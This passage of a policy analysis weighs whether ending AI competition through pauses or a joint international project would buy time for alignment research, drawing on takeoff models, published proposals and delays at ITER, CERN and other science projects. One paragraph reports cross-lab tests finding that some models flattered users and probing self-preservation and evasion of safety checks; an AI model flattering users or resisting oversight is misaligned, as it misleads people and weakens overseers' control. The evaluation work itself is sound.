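Rivalry has also given researchers who disagree with their employer somewhere else to work. Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 and co-founded Anthropic because he thought OpenAI had become too commercial, according to Mint. Anthropic now has 119 safety staff, almost a third of the total that Glass.ai found at the four companies. Some of them would presumably have worked on safety at OpenAI otherwise, so it would be wrong to credit competition with all of them. But if a single project neglected alignment, its critics would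 have no other frontier developer to join, and they couldn't start one if the member countries had banned it.

Rivals also copy each other. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within the following year, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company*. This fits the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, although these policies are not themselves alignment research.

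Independent research programmes are valuable partly because one team can check another. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Anthropic looked at whether OpenAI's models flattered users, supported dangerous actions, tried to preserve themselves or got around safety checks. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Except for o3, the models it tested flattered users to some degree. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made things up or tended to manipulate. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

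A rival has more reason than a company's own staff to look hard for mistakes in the company's models, and it knows what to look for. But the exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models did not include GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. It took place in the same month that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. Competition therefore gave each company an independent examiner but also made both wary of giving each other access.

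Cooperation on safety went further in September 2026, when OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, would be "deeply suspicious" if AI companies asked for an exemption. OpenAI said it did not need one. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats. With such a law, rivals could check each other more often without merging, and the field could keep its separate research programmes during a coordinated slowdown. A single international project would have to set up independent teams internally, for instance two that report to different governments.

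### What competition has taken away

The same companies hire far more people to improve and sell AI than to align it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that sales-related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures show the companies' hiring priorities, but few salespeople would otherwise have become alignment researchers, so growth in capabilities research is more relevant. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggests that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff. If both rates are roughly right, alignment's share of researchers is shrinking even though the field is growing.

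Some safety staff have also left in protest. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and called for a change of culture. OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the same time. Researchers who leave can still work in the field, but outside the companies they have less access to unreleased models.

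Competition also hinders alignment research by encouraging secrecy, since a company that publishes how it trains its models helps its rivals. Outsiders then have to study systems without knowing how they were built. A commenter on Finke's analysis wrote that frontier developers rarely share research that would improve frontier models, but that many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. If that is right, secrecy has limited alignment research less than it has limited other AI research. But Finke's acquaintances among DeepMind's safety researchers report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish.

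Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes safety research less effective. They use a simple model by Carlsmith in which developers can safely build AI up to some level of capability, the safety range. Alignment research raises that level, while capability research pushes the most advanced AI towards it. Much of safety research tries to find out where that level is and how close AI is to it, by testing for dangerous abilities, checking models for hidden objectives and forecasting progress. Knowing that the next model will be unsafe is of little use to a developer that can't stop. On this view, the same amount of alignment research gives less protection in a race.

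The short pauses of 2026 are a partial answer, but developers would find it much harder to act on research that warned of a danger before any incident and recommended waiting a year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leads to less safety progress at every level of capability, and less in total before any given level. If racing doubles the speed of development, better models replace each generation twice as quickly, and researchers have half as long to learn from it. This argument assumes that all else is equal, which it may not be. If development is twice as fast because companies have twice the money, and the share for alignment stays the same, researchers have half the time but twice the resources. The cumulative total then doesn't change, as in one version of the worked example. The total falls if racing also lowers the share, or if the research needs elapsed time that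 money cannot replace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do expect the share to fall, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to put people and AI systems to work on capabilities instead.

OpenAI's best-known promise to alignment research was about that share. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align superintelligent AI. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, as Gan records. Because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI already had, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

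OpenAI never fulfilled even that commitment to the team, according to a May 2024 Fortune report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Within a year of the announcement, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left, according to Mint. Competition is a plausible reason for the broken commitment, because chips that serve customers or train the next model are worth more to a company with rivals close behind. But the episode doesn't prove that competition was the cause, and a single project could break the same promise if its member governments were impatient for results.

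OpenAI has since accepted a large compute overhead for safety while still racing. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring is a way to check models at work and doesn't by itself show how to align better ones, so this figure isn't comparable with the pledge. But it does suggest that a developer can spend much more on safety while competing when it thinks it has to.

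A project or slowdown meant to raise the cumulative total would therefore have to commit a fixed percentage of its current resources, rather than its founding year's resources, to alignment and let outsiders check it. Checking would be difficult because, as Gan points out, inspectors can detect and count chips but would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some legitimate safety research makes models more capable.

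## How much calendar time ending the race could add

A guaranteed share for alignment research would achieve more if dangerous AI also arrived later. Nobody can measure how long an agreement would delay it, because there will be only one arrival date to observe. A simple model can still show which restraints delay AI substantially and which barely delay it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models one developer during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends with top-expert-level AI. As in Gan's model of safety research, the developer's compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and the pace of progress at any given capability level grows with the square root of research compute. Research also becomes ten times as productive over the period because better models help with it. At full speed, the takeoff lasts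 18 months, an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model illustrates a mechanism rather than predicting dates.

| Restraint | Length of takeoff (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Half the usual share of compute for capability research | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| No new chips at all | 31.7 | 13.7 |
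| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| 36-month pause at the start | 39.6 | 21.6 |

Gan's papers report the results for no restraint, the halved share and the 36-month pause. The others follow from the same equations.

### Sources of delay

Companies buy chips partly because they fear falling behind, so spending would probably drop if the race ended. Unless the drop were severe, the delay would be modest. A developer whose compute doubled half as often would finish only 4.5 months later, since it would still have the chips it had already installed. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research has a similar effect. It slows progress by only 29% at first, and the growing stock of chips makes up some of the loss.

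A deliberate pause can also add less than its own length. In the model, a developer that pauses for a year at the start has four times as many chips when it resumes, so it advances twice as fast at every level of capability. The pause therefore delays top-expert-level AI by only about five months. A year's pause starting in month 15, when the developer is halfway up the capability scale, adds nearly eleven months, because little work remains for the extra chips to speed up. If the agreement also stopped the developer from buying chips during the pause, the delay would be a full year. In each case, safety researchers would have twelve months with an unchanging model, but they would have different amounts of time afterwards.

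Forethought wants its proposed international project to be able to pause "for a few months at a time" during the intelligence explosion, which is late in the process, when a pause adds the most. The proposal doesn't specify how many pauses there would be. Three pauses of three months, for example, would add at most nine months.

Required safety reviews work like pauses if development has to wait for the result. Under the law that Amodei proposed in November, a much more capable model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days. If developers built three such models between today's systems and a dangerous one, the law would add at most six to nine months, and less if they made progress in other ways while they waited. The AI Futures Project described a stricter system, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a limit on it. Gan represents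 this system as a 12-month pause, which is again an assumption.

Safety reviews may add no time if companies don't have to wait for them. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an accord of this kind does not slow the race, and safety rules can even speed it up. When three racing companies in the model have to raise their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, because the lower risk makes moving fast less dangerous to them. They then finish about two months sooner. Real companies would probably react less strongly, since the companies in the model lose nothing when they take compute away from customers.

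Organisational friction would slow a single international project whether or not its members wanted delay. Forethought counts bureaucracy among its main worries. Under its proposal, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, releasing a model, and limiting the values the AI is trained to follow. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them, so if every share carried a vote, all nine together would barely reach two-thirds. The project would also spread its data centres across the member countries and divide the encrypted model among the founders. Large scientific collaborations give some idea of how much time such arrangements add. But friction may delay safety tests as easily as training runs, so it is a poor substitute for a planned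 delay.

### What a merged project could do faster

Merging competitors would also speed up AI development in some ways. Forethought points out that a project with the combined resources of several countries might have a larger lead over its rivals than an American project would. The members could share costs and recruit from one another's populations. They could also persuade ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to expand production. Companies that had kept their best training methods secret would share them inside the project, and their researchers could stop repeating one another's experiments.

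Gan's square-root assumption gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose three equal companies merge, each of which had used half of its compute for capability research. If the merged project keeps that share, it has three times the research compute of any one company and progresses √3, or about 1.73, times as fast. The 18-month takeoff would then take 12.5 months, so ending the race would bring top-expert-level AI almost half a year sooner.

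To return to the pace of one of the original companies, the project must cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 16.7%. To run at half that pace, it needs a quarter of one company's research compute, because pace scales with the square root of compute. That is one twelfth of what the three companies had together, so the share falls to about 4.2%. The project would have to give nearly 96% of its compute to safety work and customers, a larger shift away from capability research than any frontier developer has attempted. Even then, the takeoff would last 26.6 months rather than 36, because the stock of chips would keep doubling.

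These numbers depend heavily on how the pace is assumed to grow with research compute. If the pace were proportional to compute, merging would triple it, and running at half the pace of one company would require cutting the research share to one sixth of its original level. If the pace grew only with the fourth root of compute, merging would raise it by 32%, but running at half of one company's pace would require cutting the share to one forty-eighth. If sharing secrets also made research 20% more productive, the share in the main example would have to fall further, from one twelfth of its original level to about one seventeenth.

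The 1.73 could also be too high. Three companies make separate attempts at each problem, and the fastest one determines the date. A merged project that settled on one approach could choose badly and have no competitor to show it the mistake.

The example so far has used a fixed research share for the project. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the companies choose their own shares, and ending the race does delay the takeoff. Three racing companies complete it in 18 months. If they keep their chips separate but follow a common rule that maximises their joint value, it takes 69 months. One of them will win the commercial prize at any speed, so they gain nothing as a group by hurrying, while more time for safety research makes them more likely to survive. If the rule can delay arrival by at most twelve months, the takeoff takes 30 months and the probability of catastrophe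 falls from 75% to 47%.

But the companies in that model believe that full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that safety research reduces it. If extra time produced no safety knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. A real project with a monopoly might still go ahead at full speed if its leaders believed that the danger was small or that waiting would not reduce it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a simple majority settles everything except major decisions, and the list of major decisions does not include a pause. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could therefore probably refuse a pause by itself, unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds majority, required one.

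### The published figures

The longest detailed schedule is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes its Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions to keep progress closer to its historical pace. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

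Up to half of the ten years that Plan A adds come from one long pause. According to Gan, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes companies pushing in the early 2030s to train more AI, faster, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Without the agreement, top-expert-level AI would have arrived by 2030, since it would have come no later than superintelligence. The plan therefore delays top-expert-level AI by at least five years and superintelligence by ten.

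The year 2040 is also less firm than the plan's title implies. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes on Astral Codex Ten that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the AI systems reported that they needed that long to be sure of alignment.

The AI Futures Project has also outlined an alternative, Plan S, which would start with a halt of at least three to five years. Developers would then move towards top-expert-level AI and then superintelligence much more slowly than in Plan A. Lifland prefers Plan A, mainly because he doubts that any agreement would last long enough for Plan S.

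*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers alignment far from solved. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Some models on the market in 2025 had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, so the halt would take effect at once. It would last until certain conditions were met, possibly including a field of alignment research with a record of success over many years.

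| Proposal | Published figure | What kind of figure it is | Default date it starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Pauses of a few months at a time | Assumption about what a monopoly would make possible | None; the pauses come during the intelligence explosion |
| Amodei's call to pace development | "An extra year or two" | Assumption about how much delay would help | Whenever models would otherwise reach critical capabilities |
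| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Superintelligence ten years later, in 2040 | Target | 2030, which is a forecast |
| Plan S | A halt of at least three to five years, then slow progress | Target | Presumably 2030, as in Plan A |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Potentially decades; five years "might not be enough" | Target, which assumes that alignment is hard | Cites forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research |

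The five figures measure different things, and none is a forecast of how much delay an agreement would achieve. Forethought's and Plan S's figures are lengths of pauses, and in the takeoff model a pause adds less time than its length if chips keep accumulating. Plan A's ten years is a difference between arrival dates, but only if the 2030 forecast is right.

### How the default date changes the answer

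Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The default in AI 2040, published in July 2026, is close to the early end of that range, because superintelligence arriving in 2030 would presumably mean that AI had automated most AI research somewhat earlier.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the kind of agreement. Suppose that an agreement starts in January 2027 and that progress towards automated research is otherwise steady. Three simple rules would delay it as follows:

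| Rule | Delay if the default is January 2028 | Delay if the default is January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for two years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Run at half the normal pace | 1 year | 6 years |
| Prohibit it until January 2040 | 12 years | 7 years |

A halt adds the same amount of time whether the capability is near or far away. A proportional slowdown adds much more when the capability is far away, because there is more remaining work to slow down. An agreement with a fixed end date adds less time the further away the capability is. Plan A adds ten years, but it would add only five if superintelligence had not been due until 2035, even though the agreement would be no weaker.

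The agreement's start date matters just as much. In Plan A, governments reach an agreement in 2029. If AI automated its own research in January 2028, an agreement signed a year later could not delay that capability and could only restrain how developers used it. If that capability would otherwise arrive in January 2033, the same agreement could add two years through a halt, four by halving the pace of progress, or seven through a ban until 2040. Governments that expect slow progress have less reason to sign early, but a median forecast of 2033 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier arrival.

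### Whether the race sets the pace

All of this assumes that developers would slow down if they stopped racing. They may already be going as fast as chips, electricity and ideas allow, in which case competition barely speeds them up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute growth will slow even though investors could in theory pay for far more. Because returns are uncertain, investors are likely to expand in steps, waiting to see how each new product sells. Larger projects also take longer to go from decision to finished product. Competition does little to speed up construction, and a data centre can't open until it has power.

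If this is right, the default date is later than the fast forecasts suggest, and an agreement to end the race would add less time. But capabilities showed no slowdown by November 2026, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A chip shortage also limits only the total computing power available. Developers still decide how much of it to spend on capability research, and competition affects that decision. The limit also depends partly on the race, because investors who expect a winner to take most of the market will pay for more factories and power stations. Forethought's project might loosen the limit, since its members would help expand chip production and give the project priority for chips.

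Physical limits on compute growth would also make an agreement more effective. In the takeoff model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 5.2 months if compute doubles every six months and 6.8 months if it doubles every year, because fewer chips accumulate during the pause when growth is slower.

A shortage of ideas would have the opposite effect on an agreement that controls only chips. If the pace of progress grows with the fourth root of compute, a developer that loses half of its research compute slows down by only 16%. The agreement would then have to restrict research as well to gain much time. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and they think a ban is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research.

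## Delays in international science projects as evidence

If sharing a project among several governments were enough to slow it down, a joint AI project would delay dangerous capabilities even if its members never agreed to slow down. Four large science collaborations are worth examining for this effect because each missed its first target date by years.

| Project | Date first planned | Date achieved or now planned | Change in cost | Official explanation |
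|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | 2018 for a first test | 2034 for the start of research | About four times the first estimates | Pandemic, difficult new components, faulty parts, optimistic planning |
| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva | 2005 | First beam in 2008, high-energy research from 2010 | Accelerator up by about 18% in a 2001 review | Expensive magnets, excavation problems, a smaller budget, an electrical fault |
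| International Space Station | 1994, then 2002 after a redesign | 2011 | NASA's development estimate rose from $17.4 billion (1993) to at least $24 billion (2000) | A late Russian module, cost growth, the loss of the shuttle Columbia |
| Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope in Australia and South Africa | 2020 for the full telescope | 2030 or later in Australia and 2032 in South Africa, for a reduced telescope | From €1.5 billion for all of it to €2.1 billion to build about a tenth and run it until 2030 | Shortage of funds, underestimated costs |

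### How the four projects fell behind

ITER will test whether nuclear fusion could become a practical source of energy. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. Construction began in 2010, with a target of producing the first plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 the project's council moved that target to 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The newest plan, in ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), drops the 2025 test and starts research in 2034.

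Those nine years overstate the latest delay. The 2025 test would have been brief, with a 150th of the full electric current and little scientific value. The date for reaching full magnetic energy has slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the date for operating with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power, by four years, to 2039. The new plan adds €5 billion to ITER's cost, though the members were still reviewing that figure when the director-general announced it. Gizmodo, citing *Scientific American*, put the total cost at more than $22 billion.

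ITER has kept to the new plan so far. According to ITER (2025), it was slightly ahead of schedule and under cost in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the nine modules that make up the reactor's core, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25–26 November, and the last two are due by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Two years is a small part of a schedule that runs to 2039. But the same seven members run the project as before, so some of the earlier delay probably came from bad planning that a joint project can correct.

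In 1994 the member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in two stages that would end in 2008, because they could not afford to build it all at once. Money and equipment from the United States, Japan and other outside countries then let them plan to build it in a single stage by 2005, so in this case adding countries brought the planned date forward. In 2001 a review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than its budget of 2.6 billion, and CERN moved the date to 2007. The first beam circulated in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty connection between two magnets caused a helium leak that wrecked part of the machine and delayed high-energy research until March 2010.

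President Reagan proposed a space station in 1984 and wanted it built within a decade. Russia joined in 1993, after several redesigns, and the partners then aimed to finish in 2002. No crew could live aboard until the Russian living quarters arrived in July 2000, about two years late because the Russian government had not paid for the work on time. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two years. It completed its part of the assembly in 2011.

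The Square Kilometre Array has been scaled back as well as delayed. The 2006 plan was for about 4,000 dishes. In 2013 the members settled for a first phase with 250 dishes in Africa, and in 2017 they cut that to 130 after the price rose by €150 million, according to Physics World's *Square Kilometre Array hit with further cost hike and delay*. By September 2024 the members had paid for roughly 10% of the dishes and antennas once planned and had postponed the second phase because they lacked money, according to Nature's *Worlds largest telescope pauses expansion amid funding crunch* (2024).

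Even the reduced telescope has been delayed repeatedly. In February 2025, SKAO, the organisation building it, gave a date of 2028 for both sites (*Scientific Timeline*, 2025). *The Dawes Review 13* (2025) gave expected dates of 2029 for Australia and 2031 for South Africa. By January 2026 the dates were 2030 or later for Australia and 2032 for South Africa, after costs had risen by about €100 million in six months, according to SKACH (2026), the Swiss consortium in the project. The builders have also deferred 50 of the 307 antenna stations planned for the reduced Australian site (*21cmEMUv3*, 2026).

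### Why sharing work among countries takes time

Members of these projects often contribute parts instead of money. Each government wants its own industry to get the work, so officials divide the parts among the member countries. ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine sectors that must fit together to within a few millimetres. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two. In 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors, and by November 2024 it had delivered all four. World Nuclear News reports that Europe delivered its last sector in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began. In a presentation on the new ITER plan, Becoulet puts late deliveries, such as that of the vacuum vessel, first among the reasons for changing the schedule.

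A national project also depends on many suppliers, but its director can usually replace a bad one, whereas ITER's director cannot replace Europe. If seven suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of delivering an essential part on time, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. Contributions in kind also make overruns harder to see. According to *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, they are the reason nobody can say exactly what ITER costs.

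Deciding by consensus delays projects early on. From late 2003 to June 2005, ITER's members could not agree whether to build it in France or Japan. In 2012, the members of the Square Kilometre Array failed to choose a single site, so they split the telescope between two continents. This settled the dispute but left them with two sites to equip.

National budgets are another weakness, because a parliament that votes on funding every year can withdraw it. Germany left the telescope project in 2015, and New Zealand announced in 2019 that it would leave. The United States left ITER at the end of the 1990s and returned in 2003. SKAO's *Our construction journey* explains that the telescope's builders planned the reduced version first, to match the money they expected.

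None of this accounts for the difficulty of building something for the first time. ITER's main set of magnets has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the previous record holder. A country building ITER alone would have had to solve the same problems.

### National projects are late too

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has spent decades comparing the planned and actual costs of large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. Most of the projects studied were ordinary national or local ones such as roads, railways and buildings. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), by Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, found that 245 large dams cost on average 96% more than planned and took 44% longer to build.

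The four science projects look less unusual next to these figures. The fairest starting point is final approval or the start of construction, since earlier promises, such as the telescope's 2006 plan, come before anyone has a proper design. From that point, the Large Hadron Collider took about 12 years to produce its first beam instead of the planned nine. The South African part of the Square Kilometre Array should take about 11 years instead of eight, although the telescope will be smaller than its builders intended. Both overruns are a little over a third, less than the average dam's. The Space Station took 18 years instead of nine, and ITER will need 24 instead of eight.

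Projects run by a single country can overrun just as badly. In 2017 the Australian government expected its Snowy 2.0 hydroelectric scheme to cost A$2 billion and take about four years. Hannam (2026) reported in *Very disappointing* that the estimate had doubled again, to as much as A$25 billion, with completion at the end of 2029. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, cost almost four times its original budget, much the same ratio as ITER, and opened about five years late. The United States also tried to build a bigger collider than CERN's, the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion of spending, when the estimated cost had more than doubled.

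So being international does not by itself make a project later than other large projects. How the partners organise it seems to matter more. CERN has a permanent laboratory, its own engineers and regular cash contributions from its members, and it built most of its collider under one management. ITER divided the work on a single machine among seven members from the start, and it is by far the most delayed of the four. Four cases are too few to show how much of ITER's extra delay came from that division and how much from the difficulty of fusion.

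### The Human Genome Project and its rival

The Human Genome Project was also international, and it finished early. It began in 1990 with a plan to sequence the whole human genome by 2005 for $3 billion. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China did the work. They announced completion in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule and within budget, although the methods of the time could not sequence about 8% of the genome, and that part was not completed until 2022.

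In May 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's cost. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the project's main British funder, roughly doubled its contribution. That autumn the project's American leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due by 2001. A few months later they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

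Faster sequencing machines also helped speed up the public project. They came onto the market at about the same time as Celera appeared, and both sides bought them. But the public project's leaders kept 2005 as the official completion date until they had a rival, then changed the project's dates within months. The episode is good evidence that a joint project can go faster than its managers planned when a rival threatens to finish first. Removing a joint AI project's rivals would therefore probably slow it down, even with the same staff and money.

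The genome project could speed up in response to Celera because different centres could sequence different stretches of DNA, so more money and machines produced results sooner. ITER now has rivals too, private companies that promise fusion power well before 2039, but it cannot speed up much while it waits for parts that have to fit together. ITER (2026) reports that the project has started passing knowledge to these companies. AI development is closer to the genome project, because researchers can run many experiments at once and get results within days.

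Celera also prompted the public project's leaders to put a rough draft ahead of a finished, carefully checked sequence, and most of the checking came after the joint announcement. This was harmless for a genome, because mistakes in the draft could be corrected later. A developer that releases a powerful AI system before checking it might not be able to correct its mistakes afterward.

### What carries over to AI

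ITER had to build its vacuum vessel, but the chips, data centres and trained staff that an AI project would need already exist. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so it could start with a working model and copy it to another site within a day.

Contributions in kind would also delay an AI project less than a reactor. Forethought would let members contribute money, services or products, and a member might well contribute chips. A reactor can't be completed if one vessel sector is missing, but if a tenth of the chips arrived late, the AI project would train on the rest. On Gan's square-root assumption, it would be only about 5% slower.

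The project's buildings are the part most like the old collaborations. Forethought wants half of the compute on American territory and half in other founding countries, which would require building large new data centres or moving many chips. This construction may go better than ITER's did. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, nuclear power stations overran their budgets by an average of 120% and solar farms by 1%, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to building with small, identical units. A data centre consists mostly of identical racks, though its power supply is harder to standardise. Ordinary IT projects overran by 73% on average, so software projects are also vulnerable to bad management.

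Time spent on negotiations also has a different effect in AI. ITER's members signed their founding agreement in 2006, 21 years after American and Soviet leaders first discussed the idea. While diplomats negotiated over an AI project, companies would continue to train models. A long negotiation would therefore postpone the end of the race without delaying dangerous AI.

Governments can also set up a joint organisation quickly. Forethought models its project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that several countries founded in August 1964. Its first satellite was in orbit less than eight months later, because an American company was already building it. The countries began under provisional rules and worked out permanent ones later. Forethought's treaty would also begin with provisional rules, and would leave the permanent ones until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045,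 whichever comes first.

A merged project therefore seems more likely to face months of friction than the decades ITER faced. Suppose it spent its first year reorganising and made only half the progress of a single company, leaving it six months behind. If pooling three companies' chips then let it run 1.73 times as fast as a single company, as in the earlier estimate, it would catch up in a little over eight months. Unless the members had also agreed to slow down, dangerous capabilities could arrive as early as they would have without the merger, or sooner.

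### Chosen and accidental delay

In a *chosen delay*, the people in charge decide when to delay and state why. An *accidental delay* happens when something takes longer than they expected. Both postpone the arrival date, but they affect safety work differently.

After the 2008 accident, CERN delayed running the collider at full power because its engineers could not be sure that the other connections would survive. For three years they ran it at little more than half of its design energy, and physicists discovered the Higgs boson using these weaker beams. The engineers reinforced the connections in 2013 and 2014, and then raised the energy. A coordinated slowdown would likewise give researchers time to work with the AI systems that already exist.

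An accidental delay stops whatever work depends on the late part. If a government held up security clearances for six months, neither safety nor capability researchers could start work. If new chips arrived late, both groups would have to share the old ones, and managers already behind schedule might well give capability research priority. A six-month delay might therefore add no useful time for alignment research.

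Managers can sometimes make good use of an accidental delay. Once ITER could no longer meet the 2025 date, its planners dropped the weak early test and used the time to reduce risks. They will cool some of the magnets to their working temperature before installing them, and fit a temporary inner wall that can take damage during the first experiments. Before using deuterium-tritium fuel, they will also fully test the system that protects the reactor when the plasma becomes unstable. The extra years became useful because planners decided how to use them. An AI project could write such a decision into its rules in advance, for example by giving alignment researchers access to any idle chips.

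Delay can also make a project rush, as it did with the Space Station. By 2001 the station was so far over budget that NASA's leaders tied its future to a fixed deadline, the launch of a connecting module in February 2004. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that pressure to meet this date had influenced managers' decisions in the months before the accident. Russia was a partner and NASA had no rival for the station, so delay alone had created the hurry. A joint AI project that fell behind its promises to nine governments could come under the same pressure to skip tests.

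Members who lose patience can also leave. When Germany and New Zealand left the Square Kilometre Array, the remaining members had to find more money or build a smaller telescope, but neither country tried to build a competing one. A country that left an AI project could take trained researchers and knowledge of the methods with it, and it would have a reason to use them quickly. Accidental delay makes such departures more likely than chosen delay does, because the members never agreed to it and nobody can tell them when it will end.

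## How soon a rival outside the project catches up

A country that leaves a joint project, or never joins it, can go on developing AI while the members pause. The larger the members' lead, the longer they can pause before that country catches up. A developer six months ahead can spend those months on testing and alignment research before its rival has an equally capable system, but it then has no lead left for a second pause. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, recommends extending the American lead over China partly to gain more time to manage risks.

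A rival may need more months to catch up with a leader that halts than it is currently behind, because it makes some of its progress by copying the leader. It can read the leader's publications, steal its methods or distil its models, which means training a new model on their answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers dispute that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Once the leader stops, its rival soon runs out of new things to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore expects a slowdown of American companies to slow China as well.

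### The catch-up law

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this idea into a formula. Let *G* be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research, and each month it also closes a share *d* of the gap by copying. Its total speed is *a* + *dG*. Its own research adds the same amount every month, while copying adds less as the gap closes.

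After the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. If the gap was *G*₀ at the halt, then *t* months later it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens after

*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*₀/*a*) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction *dG*₀/*a* compares what the follower gains from copying at the moment of the halt with what it gains from its own research.

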